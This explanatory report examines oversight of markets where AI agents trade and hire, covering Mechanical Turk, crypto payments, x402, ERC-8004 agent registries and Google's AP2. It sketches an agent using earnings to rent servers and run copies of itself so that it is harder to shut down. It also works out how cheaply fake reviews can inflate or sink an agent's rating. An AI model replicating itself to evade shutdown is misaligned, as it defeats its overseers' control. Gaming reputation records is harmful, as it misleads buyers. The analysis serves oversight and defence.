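# Overseeing markets where AI agents trade and hire: crowdwork platforms, crypto payments and responsibility

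## How people and software came to trade in the same markets

An AI agent is a software system, now usually built around a large language model, that plans and carries out tasks using software tools such as a web browser. Since about 2024, payment companies and cryptocurrency firms have also been giving agents tools for handling money. With these tools, an agent can buy a dataset, sell its own output to another agent, or post a job for a person and pay for the result. An agent's principal is the person or company it acts for, and its operator is whoever runs its software or controls its money. The principal and operator are often the same party.

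These markets need much the same oversight as any other. Someone has to identify the traders, cap their spending, check that sellers delivered, keep out harmful jobs, measure how much is traded, watch for collusion, halt activity when something goes wrong and decide who is responsible for the damage. When one company owns the marketplace, it can do most of this. But some agents trade over cryptocurrency networks that no single company runs, and it isn't obvious who would do several of these tasks there.

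Writers disagree about which software counts as an agent. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in agentic commerce, counts a system as an autonomous financial agent if it runs on a language model, keeps hold of assets or means of payment, plans and makes transactions without a human approving each one, and deals with outside systems such as payment networks. This excludes trading bots with fixed rules and assistants that ask their user to confirm. Hui Gong's *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) bases its definition on the power to start a transaction, so a simple script with authority over funds may count, while a sophisticated chatbot that cannot commit anyone to anything does not. *SoK*'s definition is closer to how people use the word "agent", but an overseer's controls also have to cover simple scripts, because they can move the same money as a language model.

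### Mechanical Turk, 2005 to 2026

Software was hiring people long before AI agents existed. IEEE Spectrum's *Mechanical Turk Revisited* recounts that around the turn of the millennium Amazon had tens of thousands of duplicate product pages, and its engineers gave up on writing a program to remove them. People could easily spot duplicates, but it was hard to coordinate enough people to do it. Venky Harinarayan, a manager, patented a "hybrid machine/human computing arrangement" in which a central computer divided the catalogue into small pieces, such as a hundred pages of can openers, sent each piece to a worker over the internet and collected the answers. Jeff Bezos decided to sell the arrangement to other businesses, and Amazon announced Mechanical Turk on 2 November 2005. The name comes from an eighteenth-century chess-playing automaton with a human chess master hidden inside.

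At the launch, Amazon (2005) presented the service as a reversal of roles in which a program would send a task to a person, who would return the result. Jeff Barr and Luis Felipe Cabrera of Amazon described the steps in ACM Queue. A requester, the party offering work, designed a task small enough to need no context, such as deciding whether a picture contains a dog, and set a price of one cent or more. The requester then deposited the pay for the whole batch plus Amazon's 10 per cent fee. The requester's program loaded the tasks through an API, an interface through which one program uses another. Crowdworkers, people who take small paid tasks from many requesters, picked tasks on the website and submitted answers. The program checked repeatedly for finished work, fetched it and approved what was acceptable, and approval released the pay. To the programmer, this looked like a remote procedure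 call, the ordinary way for one program to have another computer run a function and return the output.

A later developer guide, Amazon's *Creating HITs*, shows that a requester's program could post a job (a "human intelligence task", or HIT) with one call, CreateHIT. The call had fields for a title, the question, the reward, the number of workers wanted, the seconds each had to finish, any qualifications they needed and the delay before automatic approval, but none for whether a person had decided to post the job.

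On Mechanical Turk, a single company, Amazon, held the control points over accounts, payments and listings. A control point is a party or component that can refuse, freeze or halt transactions.

According to Amazon's *FAQs* for Mechanical Turk (MTurk) workers, Amazon reviewed each application, verified the applicant's identity, if necessary from a government document, and required tax information before the first task. Amazon's *Important updates on MTurk marketplace integrity, Worker identity and Requester tools* adds phone verification and periodic audits for re-used or cloned identities. These checks were aimed at Sybil accounts, which are multiple accounts that one party runs and passes off as independent people. According to Amazon's *Happenings at MTurk*, if a worker had created accounts in bulk, Amazon might close all of them without warning.

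Amazon controlled payments just as closely. Amazon's *Participation Agreement* required requesters to make every payment to workers through Amazon's own processing service, which Amazon's *Legal & Licenses* identifies as Amazon Payments, Inc., a licensed money transmitter. Amazon could limit an account's transfers and withdrawals, and could hold funds in cases of suspected fraud, a dispute or a request from law enforcement. It could also suspend any account or remove any task immediately, for any reason. Amazon's *Acceptable Use Policy* banned jobs such as writing fake reviews and collecting workers' phone numbers, and allowed Amazon to block individual transactions.

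Amazon took on few duties with these powers. In the same agreement, it disclaimed responsibility for screening requesters or workers, for the legality of tasks and for settling disputes. The requester alone decided whether to accept work, and a worker whose answers were rejected could write to the requester but had no guarantee of a reply. *Taking A HIT* (2016) criticised this as a "hands-off approach" and described the dealings as mostly anonymous and legally ambiguous. Workers supplied part of the missing oversight themselves. They reviewed requesters on Turkopticon, a site outside Amazon's control, so that others could check before accepting a job. The group behind the site later took complaints about suspensions and mass rejections to Amazon.

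When Amazon did use its powers, it sometimes penalised the wrong people. Computer Weekly's *Amazon Mechanical Turk workers suspended without explanation* reports that hundreds of workers lost access to their accounts from 16 May 2024, probably because of a fault in the payments system. Krystal Kauffman (2026), in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, recalls security checks that could ban members of one household for sharing an internet address. Kauffman was a worker and then an organiser with Turkopticon, so this is one side's account, but it fits Amazon's published terms. When judging a market, it helps to ask separately whether a party can step in, whether it has to, and who corrects its mistakes. On Mechanical Turk, Amazon could step in, mostly did not have to, and was left to correct its own mistakes.

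The market also depended on Amazon choosing to keep it open. Amazon stopped taking new customers on 30 July 2026, and on 25 August it announced in a banner that the service would close on 30 September, which it did. The only reason it gave was an "assessment" of its programs. The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026) cites an organiser who said that the platform had been in decline for years as workers moved to rivals. Scale AI, Mercor and Prolific now recruit people for similar work. Amazon's documentation still listed more than 500,000 workers in 190 countries, but nobody outside the company knew how many were active. Workers had about five weeks' notice, and according to Kauffman, many learned of the closure from one another.

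### Wallets, stablecoins and smart contracts

People can use a cryptocurrency network without having an account with a company. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey from the Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts, identifies several features of these networks that matter for AI. Because of how a blockchain works, payments are irreversible, anyone can open an account and send funds without registering, and users can program the rules by which money moves.

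A blockchain is a shared record of transactions. Many computers each keep a copy and follow common rules for agreeing on the next entry, so no bank holds the master version. An account on a blockchain is called a wallet, and it has a public address and a secret key, which is essentially a very long random number. To pay someone, the holder writes a message naming the recipient and the amount and signs it with the key. The computers check the signature, which they can do without learning the key, and then add the transfer to the record. A completed payment is called a settlement. After that, no administrator can cancel it, and a refund requires the recipient to sign a new payment.

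Whoever has the key to a wallet controls the money in it. That may be the principal, an operator, a thief, or an agent whose operator has stored the key where the agent's software can use it. Creating a key is free and takes a fraction of a second, so one party can own ten thousand wallets. Extra wallets don't give their owner more influence over the blockchain's own record, because Bitcoin allocates influence over new entries by computing power and Ethereum by the coins that participants put at stake. But this doesn't help the managers of a marketplace built on the blockchain find out whether its hundred sellers are a hundred people.

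Transactions also carry a network fee for processing, which the sender normally pays in the blockchain's own currency. An agent that holds only digital dollars may therefore be unable to spend them until it acquires a little of that currency or someone else pays the fee. In x402, an open protocol that lets software pay for web resources one request at a time, an intermediary called a facilitator pays the fee.

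The digital dollars are stablecoins, cryptocurrencies whose issuers aim to keep them worth one unit of ordinary money. Bitcoin and ether swing in value, which makes it awkward to quote the price of a task in them. Allen and colleagues find that x402 and similar protocols run overwhelmingly on dollar stablecoins such as Circle's USDC and Tether's USDT. The companies that issue these coins hold reserves at large banks and answer to regulators. Circle and Tether can freeze tokens, and do so in response to sanctions requests. The recipient of a payment still holds the tokens after a freeze but can't move them.

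A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that moves funds when its coded conditions are met. It is often used for escrow, in which a third party or a program holds a payment until both sides have met agreed conditions. SingularityNET, a marketplace for AI services described in the survey, uses this kind of escrow. Developers list their services on the blockchain but run them on their own servers. The buyer's money goes into a smart contract, which releases it on delivery.

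Such a contract cannot read data from outside the blockchain, so it relies on an oracle, a component that fetches data from a named source. Allen and colleagues give the example of a weather report. An oracle can show that the report came from a particular website, but not that rain fell in New York. Escrow for paid work has the same limit, because a program can confirm that a file arrived far more easily than it can check whether the translation in it is good.

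### Software as seller, software as employer

Amazon let programs hire people on Mechanical Turk but did not let programs take jobs there. Workers agreed to use their own intelligence and judgement, and Amazon threatened to close the account of anyone who used a bot to answer tasks. It also capped the number of tasks a worker could do in a day, partly to catch automation.

That division of roles has broken down on both the selling and the buying side. Software now does work that marketplaces once sold as human, sometimes covertly, as when crowdworkers pass their tasks to a language model, and sometimes openly. SingularityNET's listings include image recognition and language processing, which are similar to the tagging and translation that requesters used to buy from people for a few cents a task. Software is also better suited than people to making very small purchases. Allen and colleagues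 attribute the long failure of micropayments on the web to the tedium of deciding whether each item was worth a few cents. An agent can decide quickly, under a policy that its user has set once.

The change in hiring is less visible, because programs had been posting jobs since 2005. But a programmer designed those jobs, which repeated a fixed question at a fixed price over a batch. An agent can discover halfway through a task that it needs a person, then write the job description, set the price and judge the result. Sites such as RentAHuman now exist so that agents can hire people. Gong rightly observes that the demand still traces back to a human or an institution, even though software starts the transaction. But the person who takes the job may be following an instruction that no other human has read.

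Requesters' programs signed their calls to Mechanical Turk with a key issued by Amazon, so that Amazon could tell which account a request came from, as Barr and Cabrera explained in ACM Queue. The signature did not show whether a person, a script or a model had thought of the job, and in 2005 hardly anyone had reason to ask.

### What a wallet gives an agent

Firms that build wallets for agents often claim that a wallet makes an agent autonomous, because the agent can then earn, spend and "survive" by itself. Allen and colleagues list this claim among the misconceptions of their field and trace it to a word that AI researchers and blockchain developers use differently.

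In AI research, an autonomous system acts on its own perception, learning and experience instead of strictly following rules that a programmer wrote in advance. The survey calls this intelligence autonomy. Blockchain developers call a smart contract autonomous because it resists tampering, censorship and shutdown, even by an administrator. This is execution autonomy. A contract that pays out a fixed sum every Friday may have execution autonomy but no intelligence, while a capable agent on a rented server makes many decisions for itself but can be shut down by the server's administrator.

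A wallet lets an agent pay, trade and use services on a blockchain without a person approving each step. It does not make the model reason any better or the server any harder to turn off. Agents can also make automated payments without a blockchain. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) points to products from conventional payment firms that let agents buy things for consumers through existing payment networks and bank accounts. According to the survey, blockchain payments do have one advantage, neutrality. The network can process an agent's transaction on the same terms as a person's, and outsiders find it hard to make the network refuse.

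*Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), by contrast, argues that systems able to acquire, manage and spend their own resources are a new kind of system and no longer purely speculative. Allen and colleagues themselves name unstoppable autonomous agents among the dangers of combining the two technologies. These positions can be reconciled. An agent that used its earnings to rent servers from several companies and ran a copy of itself on each would be harder to stop. Money would have helped, but the resilience would come from the spare copies, and each company could still shut down the copy on its servers if it knew what it was hosting.

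An overseer is likely to get stuck on that last condition, since a wallet's address does not reveal where the software behind it runs. Switching off the agent also leaves its money in place. Anyone with a copy of the key can still spend it, and any smart contract the agent has started will keep running.

### Three arrangements of control

Ordinary contracts often leave gaps, and when something happens that neither side foresaw, a court or the platform hosting the deal fills them. Designers of blockchain protocols try to rely on either as little as possible, by using cryptography to make some misconduct impossible and financial penalties to make the rest expensive. Allen and colleagues draw this contrast in general terms. For oversight, it helps to divide blockchain systems by whether payments still pass through anyone identifiable.

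Some markets are run by a single company that admits the traders, handles the money and can expel anyone. Mechanical Turk was such a market. An agent may trade in a market like this, but through an account that the company can close.

The second arrangement is an open protocol with identifiable intermediaries. Anyone may write software that follows the protocol, and no owner admits or expels traders. Payments still pass through the stablecoin's issuer, a facilitator and perhaps a company that manages wallets. USDC payments over x402 work this way. Each firm can refuse to do its part of a transaction, though it may see little of the rest. A trader refused by one facilitator can look for another, but the issuer is harder to avoid because every USDC payment uses tokens that Circle can freeze.

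Under the third arrangement, smart contracts hold and move the funds, and nobody can pause or change the code or exclude a particular trader. Gong expects agents to experiment in these markets first, because software can already use the contracts from a wallet, whereas a bank would require an account, an identity check and money laundering screening. Gong adds that this does not make such markets safer.

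Claims to belong to the third group deserve some suspicion. The survey repeats a common complaint that many cryptocurrency projects are "decentralized in name only", and the label means little until someone has checked whether a developer kept a key that can alter or pause the contract. Mixed cases are also common. A contract with no administrator still depends on Circle if it holds USDC, and SingularityNET combines escrow on a blockchain with services on servers that their owners can shut down. It makes more sense to classify each component of a market than to accept one description of the whole.

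The jobs of oversight fall to different parties under each arrangement, and under the third some fall to nobody.

| Job | Market run by one platform | Open protocol with identifiable intermediaries | Smart contracts with no one in charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying who stands behind an agent | The platform, when it opens the account | Intermediaries, each for its own customers | Nobody at entry; investigators can follow wallets on the public record |
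| Limiting what an agent spends | The platform, through account limits; the principal, through the prepaid balance | The principal or operator, through wallet settings; intermediaries, by refusing payments | The principal or operator, by funding the wallet sparingly or coding limits into it beforehand |
| Checking that sellers delivered | The requester; the platform, if it chooses to review disputes | The buyer, or a checker whom both sides accept | The contract, for conditions it can test; otherwise an oracle or checker named in its code |
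| Screening jobs and protecting workers | The platform | The website that lists the jobs | Any website that displays the jobs; otherwise only the workers |
| Measuring how much trade is real | The platform, from private records | Anyone can count settlements; intermediaries know more about who made them | Anyone can count settlements; nobody holds customer records |
| Testing how agents behave | Developers and researchers before release; the platform during trade | Developers and researchers; intermediaries see only their own part of the trade | Developers and researchers, who can also study the public record |
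| Stopping or reversing trade | The platform, by suspending accounts and withholding funds | The stablecoin issuer, by freezing tokens; facilitators, by declining payments; hosts, by shutting down servers | The operator or host can stop the agent; nobody can stop the contract unless its code allows it |
| Deciding who answers for a transaction | Courts and regulators, starting from the platform's records and terms | Courts and regulators, starting from the intermediaries | Courts and regulators, once they have found a person to hold responsible |

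## Finding out who stands behind an agent

Someone who receives an order online may want to know whether software placed it, which agent placed it, and who that agent's principal is. Answering one of these questions often does little to answer the others. A ticket seller who reserves seats for humans needs only to tell people from software. A company choosing between two translation agents wants to identify each one, because a good record is useful only if it belongs to the agent that will do the next job. An investigator following stolen money wants to identify the principal.

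A wallet's signature shows only that someone with the key made the payment. Even if the same key signs twice, the operator may have changed the agent's model in between. Several parties may also stand between the wallet and the principal. Gong describes a financial firm that delegates a task to an agent, which then relies on an outside model, a wallet operator and other agents. Knowing the firm's name would not show whether every step had stayed within the firm's instructions.

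### Whether an agent must declare itself

On a shopping site, the principal is usually easy to identify, because the agent logs in to its user's account. But the shop may not know that software is doing the shopping. Amazon has been in a dispute with the AI company Perplexity over this since November 2025. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), Amazon sued over Comet, a browser whose AI assistant can log in to a user's Amazon account, look at products and start a purchase. Amazon alleged unauthorised access under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a US anti-hacking law, and California's equivalent.

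Amazon could rely on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a platform could revoke an outside company's access even when users had willingly shared their passwords. If the company continued after receiving a cease-and-desist letter, it violated the CFAA. A district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity.

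The Ninth Circuit lifted that injunction on 4 August 2026, becoming the first federal appeals court to rule on agents under the CFAA, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The ruling depended on who had "accessed" Amazon's computers. In a passage quoted by ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), the court described how the assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions for navigating the site. But the connection to Amazon came from the user's computer. McCarthy (2026) explains in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* that the judges therefore treated the assistant as a tool and the user as the person who accessed the site. They also worried that Amazon's reading of the CFAA could expose ordinary users to criminal liability.

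In August, Amazon asked the full court to reconsider (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). On 10 September the court refused, leaving the August ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

These rulings do not settle whether an agent must declare itself. The August opinion covers only "access" under the anti-hacking laws and only the facts before the court, which would be different for an agent that connected to Amazon from its developer's servers. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman expects courts to look more closely at how much a provider does for its users, and thinks the provider would at some undefined point become the legally relevant actor. The court also noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service, so for now a duty to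 declare an agent is most likely to come from a site's contract with its customers.

Amazon has since turned to contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity on 21 September, the day after it began blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant. Customers who sent Muse to shop saw a notice that an unauthorised agent breached the conditions they had accepted. Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself while browsing and appeared to capture customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse could use passwords without seeing them. The notices suggest that Amazon could recognise at least some agents that did not identify themselves.

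Amazon's reasons were partly commercial, as it also objected that agents bypass the personalised recommendations on its pages. Sites can more easily turn away an agent that declares itself, so developers have a reason not to declare theirs. A rule requiring declaration would probably work better if it also limited the grounds on which a site could refuse an agent. An unchecked declaration is weak evidence anyway, and RentAHuman's labels for its requesters are unreliable.

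### Accounts and signed credentials

A platform account with an identity check is the most direct way to find a principal. The platform examines a document once, issues a password or key, and attributes everything done with that password or key to the account holder. Amazon identified requesters and workers on Mechanical Turk this way. The check does not identify the agent, because a customer can run five agents through one account or replace one with another. It also fails when someone rents out a verified account. Every platform has to repeat the check, so copies of the same passport end up in many databases.

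A signed credential can save the other platforms from repeating that work. A company first proves its identity to an issuer, such as a bank. The issuer signs a digital statement that whoever holds a particular key acts for that company, perhaps up to a spending limit and until a certain date. When the company's agent approaches a website, it presents the statement and uses the key to sign a new random number chosen by the website. The random number stops an eavesdropper from replaying an old exchange. The website then checks both signatures and confirms that the issuer has not withdrawn the credential.

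In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed giving an ID to each instance of an AI system, such as one chat session, because thousands of copies of the same model may be working for different people at once. The ID would lead to information about that instance, such as its safety certifications and whom to contact if it malfunctions. They thought IDs were most warranted where a system could have large effects, such as in financial transactions. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), also by Chan and colleagues, separates IDs from "identity binding", which ties an agent's actions to a legal person, and from certification of how the agent behaves. This matches the difference between knowing which agent one is dealing with and knowing its principal.

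*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), by Tobin South, Chan and others, sketches how to link an agent to its user with the protocols behind "sign in with" buttons. One token identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and a third records what the user has allowed the agent to do. The system is a proposal, so the paper offers little evidence of how it would hold up against people trying to cheat.

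A credential shows who authorised a key, but a thief can use the key too, and the named company may be a shell. If an agent presents the same credential everywhere, websites can combine their records of what its principal buys. The issuer could prevent this by giving the agent a different pseudonym for each website and revealing the real name only under a court order. That gives the issuer a lot of power, because it knows every name and can refuse to issue a credential. A smart contract could require a credential before accepting payment, but then the issuer would decide who could trade in a market meant to run without a central authority.

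### How an ERC-8004 registry entry works

Anyone can join an open registry without permission. ERC-8004, also called "Trustless Agents", is a standard for such registries that launched on the Ethereum blockchain on 29 January 2026 and on BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base a few days later. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard's design and how people have used it. The standard provides for three smart contracts on each blockchain, one each for agents' identities, reviews and independent checks of their work.

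To list a translation agent, for example, an operator uses a wallet to call the Identity Registry, which creates an NFT, a one-of-a-kind token that its owner can sell or give away. The registry gives the token the next free number. That number, together with the blockchain's ID and the registry's address, is the agent's identifier. The registry also records a wallet for receiving payments. The owner can change this wallet only with a signature from the new one, and the registry clears the entry when the token changes owners.

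The token can point to a registration file, usually kept outside the blockchain. The operator uses this file to state the agent's name and description, the addresses where other software can reach its services, and whether it accepts x402 payments. The file may also list registrations on other blockchains, which the standard does not verify. The operator can leave the pointer blank or change it later.

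After a job, the client's wallet can send a feedback record to the Reputation Registry. The record contains a score and up to two optional tags for what the score measures, such as "uptime". The contract rejects scores from the token's owner and its authorised operators, but accepts them from any other wallet. A reviewer can withdraw a record, which stays visible but is marked as withdrawn, and anyone can post a reply. The reviewer may link to a file with evidence of a payment or a completed task, but the contract does not require or check this evidence.

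A validation record is an independent checker's pass-or-fail verdict on the agent's work. The checker might repeat the work with its own money at stake, or rely on a cryptographic proof that a particular model produced the output. Xiong and colleagues found no working Validation Registry on the three blockchains by mid-May 2026.

The principal never has to give a name. A client can tell which registry entry it is dealing with, but the agent behind the entry may change. The owner can replace the software, or sell the token along with the reviews attached to its number.

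### What the registries contained

Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and review on the three blockchains from launch to 13 May 2026. They counted 173,473 registered agents.

| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that declares a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Wallets that left reviews | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
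| Reviewers flagged as Sybil accounts | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of reviews from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no reviews left once these are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median network fee for one review | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The researchers arrived at the 3, 4 and 15 per cent by counting valid files that declare a service, whether or not anything answers at the address. The paper's abstract describes these as agents with a "live" service endpoint, but the share of working agents may be lower. Although the test for a valid file was strict, including the files that failed it raises the shares only to 3.5, 5.2 and 15.9 per cent.

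On Ethereum, 53 per cent of entries had no link to a file, and on Base 37 per cent had none. Most entries on BSC had a valid file, but a single template describing a trading agent accounted for 49,187 registrations, almost all on that blockchain. Some operators also registered agents in bulk. On Ethereum, 446 transactions created 15,607 agents, nearly half the total.

Some of this has an innocent explanation. An operator may reserve an identity before the agent is ready, and a platform may register agents for its users. One account on Base, linked to a platform called Nookplot, received 6,975 identities and passed nearly all of them on to different wallets. But a registry entry may not even show whether it belongs to an agent. Among the Ethereum entries with a readable description, 24 per cent did not describe an agent. An overseer who treated the number of registrations as a count of agents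 in the market would be badly wrong.

### How the researchers flagged reviewers

Someone normally has to send a new wallet its first money for network fees, and the public record shows who did. Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's wallet to its first funder, then to that funder's first funder, and so on, and flagged reviewers whose money came from the same source. They also applied this rule across blockchains, so an address that funded reviewers on both Ethereum and Base linked the two groups.

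Shared funding is good evidence of coordination but does not prove it. The researchers had no list of known Sybil accounts to measure their error rate against. They excluded smart contracts as first funders, but the rule could still group unrelated customers of a cryptocurrency exchange if it sends withdrawals from an ordinary wallet. The rule can also miss real campaigns if an attacker funds each wallet from a different source or through a smart contract. On Base, the researchers separately traced 80 wallets that one operator had funded through a contract. Each wallet gave a score of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of the wallets never made another transaction.

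Reviewers' behaviour makes it harder to believe that their shared funding is a coincidence. One funder on BSC was linked to 20 wallets that wrote 21,863 reviews, about three-quarters of all the reviews on that blockchain. These wallets gave the same score, 70, in 73 per cent of their reviews, which strangers who happened to use the same exchange would be unlikely to do. A few automated reviewers clearly wrote most of the reviews on BSC, but the 59.2 per cent figure for that blockchain is based on only 76 reviewers, of which about 45 were flagged.

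The motive is less certain. A monitoring service might use several wallets to test agents and post the results. Some agents on BSC had reviews from both flagged and unflagged wallets, and removing the flagged wallets' reviews raised the agents' median score by about 9 points, which is odd if the aim was promotion. On Ethereum, removing them lowered the median by 11 points. It seems safe to conclude that a few parties produced much of the feedback, but the exact percentages are estimates, and "Sybil" here does not necessarily mean "fraudulent".

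### What false reviews cost

The median costs in the table are network fees in US dollars for a single review. Xiong and colleagues also present them as the cost of an attack, because one more top rating is enough to lift the median agent to an average of 90 out of 100. At these fees, 100 false reviews would cost $5.50 on Ethereum, 42 cents on BSC and 27 cents on Base, excluding the fee for transferring money to each new wallet. An attacker can avoid most of these transfer fees by reusing a wallet, since the contract does not limit how often one reviewer may rate an agent, and one reviewer on Base rated the same agent 1,181 times.

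Honest reviews offer little protection when false ones are this cheap. Suppose an agent has *n* honest reviews with an average of *m*, and its operator wants an average of *t* on a scale that stops at 100. The number of false top ratings needed is

*k* = *n* × (*t* − *m*) / (100 − *t*), rounded up.

If an agent has 20 honest reviews averaging 60, its operator needs 20 × 30 / 10 = 60 false reviews to raise the average to 90. On Base, these cost about 16 cents in total. Doubling the number of honest reviews doubles the cost to about 32 cents.

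The actual contract is easier to manipulate because it accepts scores far outside any sensible scale. A single review with a score of 690 would have the same effect as the 60 top ratings. A large negative score can also lower a competitor's average. The most-reviewed agent in the study had 1,552 reviews averaging 99.9, and one score of about −155,000 would have brought its average down to zero.

Using a median would keep one absurd number from skewing the result, but an attacker could still outvote the 20 honest reviewers in the example by submitting 21 top ratings for about 6 cents. Any formula a registry uses counts wallets or reviews, and an attacker can buy more of either.

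The ERC-8004 specification does not present the raw average as trustworthy. It warns about Sybil accounts, requires anyone requesting a summary to choose which reviewers to include, and leaves more careful scoring to outside services. According to Xiong and colleagues, the services that were supposed to rate the reviewers do not yet exist. Choosing reviewers would not be enough, because their scores may measure different things. Some reviewers use a five-point scale and others a hundred-point scale under the same tag, while others use the score field to record an agent's revenue in dollars.

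### Making false identities more expensive

One remedy is to require a deposit that a reviewer or agent loses for misconduct. In *Can We Govern the Agent-to-Agent Economy?*, Chaffer (2025) proposes non-transferable tokens that would serve as both an agent's identity and its deposit. Xiong and colleagues suggest a similar deposit for reviewers. If each reviewer had to deposit $10, the 60 false reviews in the example would require $600 across 60 wallets. The attacker would get the money back unless someone proved the reviews false. With a one-in-twenty chance of losing each deposit, the expected loss would be $30, compared with 16 cents in fees.

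Deposits do not require anyone to give a name, but they favour people with money to spare. An honest customer is unlikely to lock up $10 to review a purchase that cost 70 cents. Chaffer recognises that power could concentrate among rich participants and suggests capping how much any one of them can stake for voting rights. Such a cap only works if the market can tell when one party is behind several agents, which is the problem the deposit was meant to avoid. Under Chaffer's scheme, panels of people and agents with deposits of their own would judge disputes. The scheme is purely theoretical, and a party that controlled enough panel members could decide its own case.

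Another option is to accept reviews only from paying customers. On Base, only 0.6 per cent of reviews came with a claimed proof of payment, and 92.6 per cent of those were from flagged reviewers, the same share as among reviews with no evidence. But reviewers can write anything in the proof field, so this result does not show that verified proofs would fail.

Xiong and colleagues say the registry should check that the payment reached the agent's registered wallet before the review. But of the 669 reviews on Base with an x402 payment number, 668 pointed to payments into one shared escrow contract. A strict version of the check would reject all 668, including any from honest customers. An operator can also pass the check by using a second wallet to buy from its own agent, and it gets the money back minus any marketplace commission. With a 5 per cent commission, 60 one-dollar purchases would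 cost $3, which is more than 16 cents but still not much. Requiring proof of payment also makes public what a reviewer's wallet bought, and excludes anyone who used a free trial or paid by other means.

Xiong and colleagues also recommend limiting the influence of each principal instead of each wallet. A registry could do this by grouping wallets that share a funder. This requires no names, but it risks silencing unrelated customers of the same exchange, and attackers would learn to fund their wallets from different sources. Alternatively, an issuer could verify reviewers' identities. Reviewers can then use cryptography to prove that they are on the issuer's list and have not already reviewed the agent, without revealing who they are. The issuer would still exclude people without acceptable documents, and some of the people it admitted would rent out their credentials.

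None of these remedies has been tested on ERC-8004, and each would suit a different kind of market. For purchases of a few cents, a buyer may do better to ignore ratings and risk a small trial order. Where a bad seller could cause serious loss, requiring a verified principal is reasonable, even though this will keep out some honest traders.

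## Setting what an agent may spend and settling its payments

A seller who has verified an agent's principal knows whom to pursue over an unpaid bill, but the agent can still waste the principal's money. To prevent that, the principal needs spending limits, and something other than the agent has to check each payment against them before the money moves. Who can do this depends on the payment route.

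### A purchase over x402

*Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (Ling, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent buys something like a weather forecast from a website that charges one cent per request.

1. The agent's software requests the forecast, much as a browser requests a page.
2. The website's server replies with the status code 402, "Payment Required", which had been part of the web's basic protocol for years without much use. The reply states the price, the currency and the seller's wallet address.
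3. The agent's wallet signs an authorisation to move one cent to that address before a certain time. The authorisation includes a nonce, a number that works only once. The agent then repeats its request with the authorisation attached.
4. The server passes the authorisation to a facilitator, which checks that the signature is valid and that the agent's wallet holds enough money.
5. The facilitator submits the authorisation to the blockchain and pays the network fee. The stablecoin's smart contract moves the cent and marks the nonce as used.
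6. The server sends the forecast.

Some sellers deliver before the payment has settled, either to save a second or two or because they don't yet know the final price.

The facilitator checks the signature and the balance, but not whether the principal wanted a forecast or how much the agent has already spent that day. In plain x402, any spending limit therefore has to take effect before the wallet signs.

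### A purchase under Google's Agent Payments Protocol

Google introduced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in 2025. It centres on the mandate, a signed record of what the user has authorised. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) analyses the current version, which Google released in April 2026.

Suppose a user asks a shopping agent for running shoes and stays at the screen. The agent fills a cart, and the merchant signs a checkout that fixes the items and the price. The agent then requests a list of available payment methods from the credential provider, the company that manages the user's payment details. It drafts a Checkout Mandate for the merchant and a Payment Mandate for the companies that will move the money. The user sees both drafts on a "trusted surface", a screen that no language model controls. Once the user consents, the mandates are signed with either the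 user's credential or a key belonging to the agent's provider.

Both mandates contain a hash of the merchant's checkout, which is a short string computed from the checkout's contents. Changing the checkout changes the hash, so nobody can reuse the approval for a different cart. The credential provider checks the Payment Mandate and issues a payment token for this purchase. The merchant compares the Checkout Mandate with the checkout it signed, and its payment processor makes the charge. The merchant and the processor then return receipts.

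The April version also lets the agent buy while the user is away. Before leaving, the user approves "open" mandates that name the agent's key and set constraints, such as running shoes from either of two shops for at most $120. When the agent finds a pair, it signs "closed" mandates for that cart, and the credential provider and the merchant each check them against the user's constraints. Either can refuse a purchase that exceeds the limits, whereas in plain x402 nobody after the wallet can.

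If the user later disputes the charge, the mandates and receipts are evidence of what the user approved, but the right to dispute it comes from the card. Aviv and colleagues note that AP2 does not define or change what card networks and banks do with a payment. A user who paid in stablecoins under a valid mandate would gain no right to a refund from AP2.

### Which protocols people use

*How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) calls x402 the most widely deployed protocol for agents' payments, with more than 130 million payments on one blockchain by June 2026, though many of these may not be genuine trade. Its competitors include AP2, Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and the Machine Payments Protocol from Stripe and Tempo Labs. The comparison is a little unfair to these competitors, because x402 is the only protocol of the four whose payments outsiders can count in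 bulk on a public record.

AP2 seems much less established. Aviv and colleagues could not find a complete public deployment to test, so they built their own. AP2 can also use x402 to make the payment once a mandate has authorised it. Agents such as Perplexity's Comet, which shop through the user's own account, need no special protocol.

### Small payments and refunds

Card fees make very small purchases impractical. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Web4 Agent Economy*, cite the standard US online rate of the payment company Stripe, 2.9 per cent plus $0.30. For a payment of *p* dollars, the fee is

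0.029 × *p* + 0.30.

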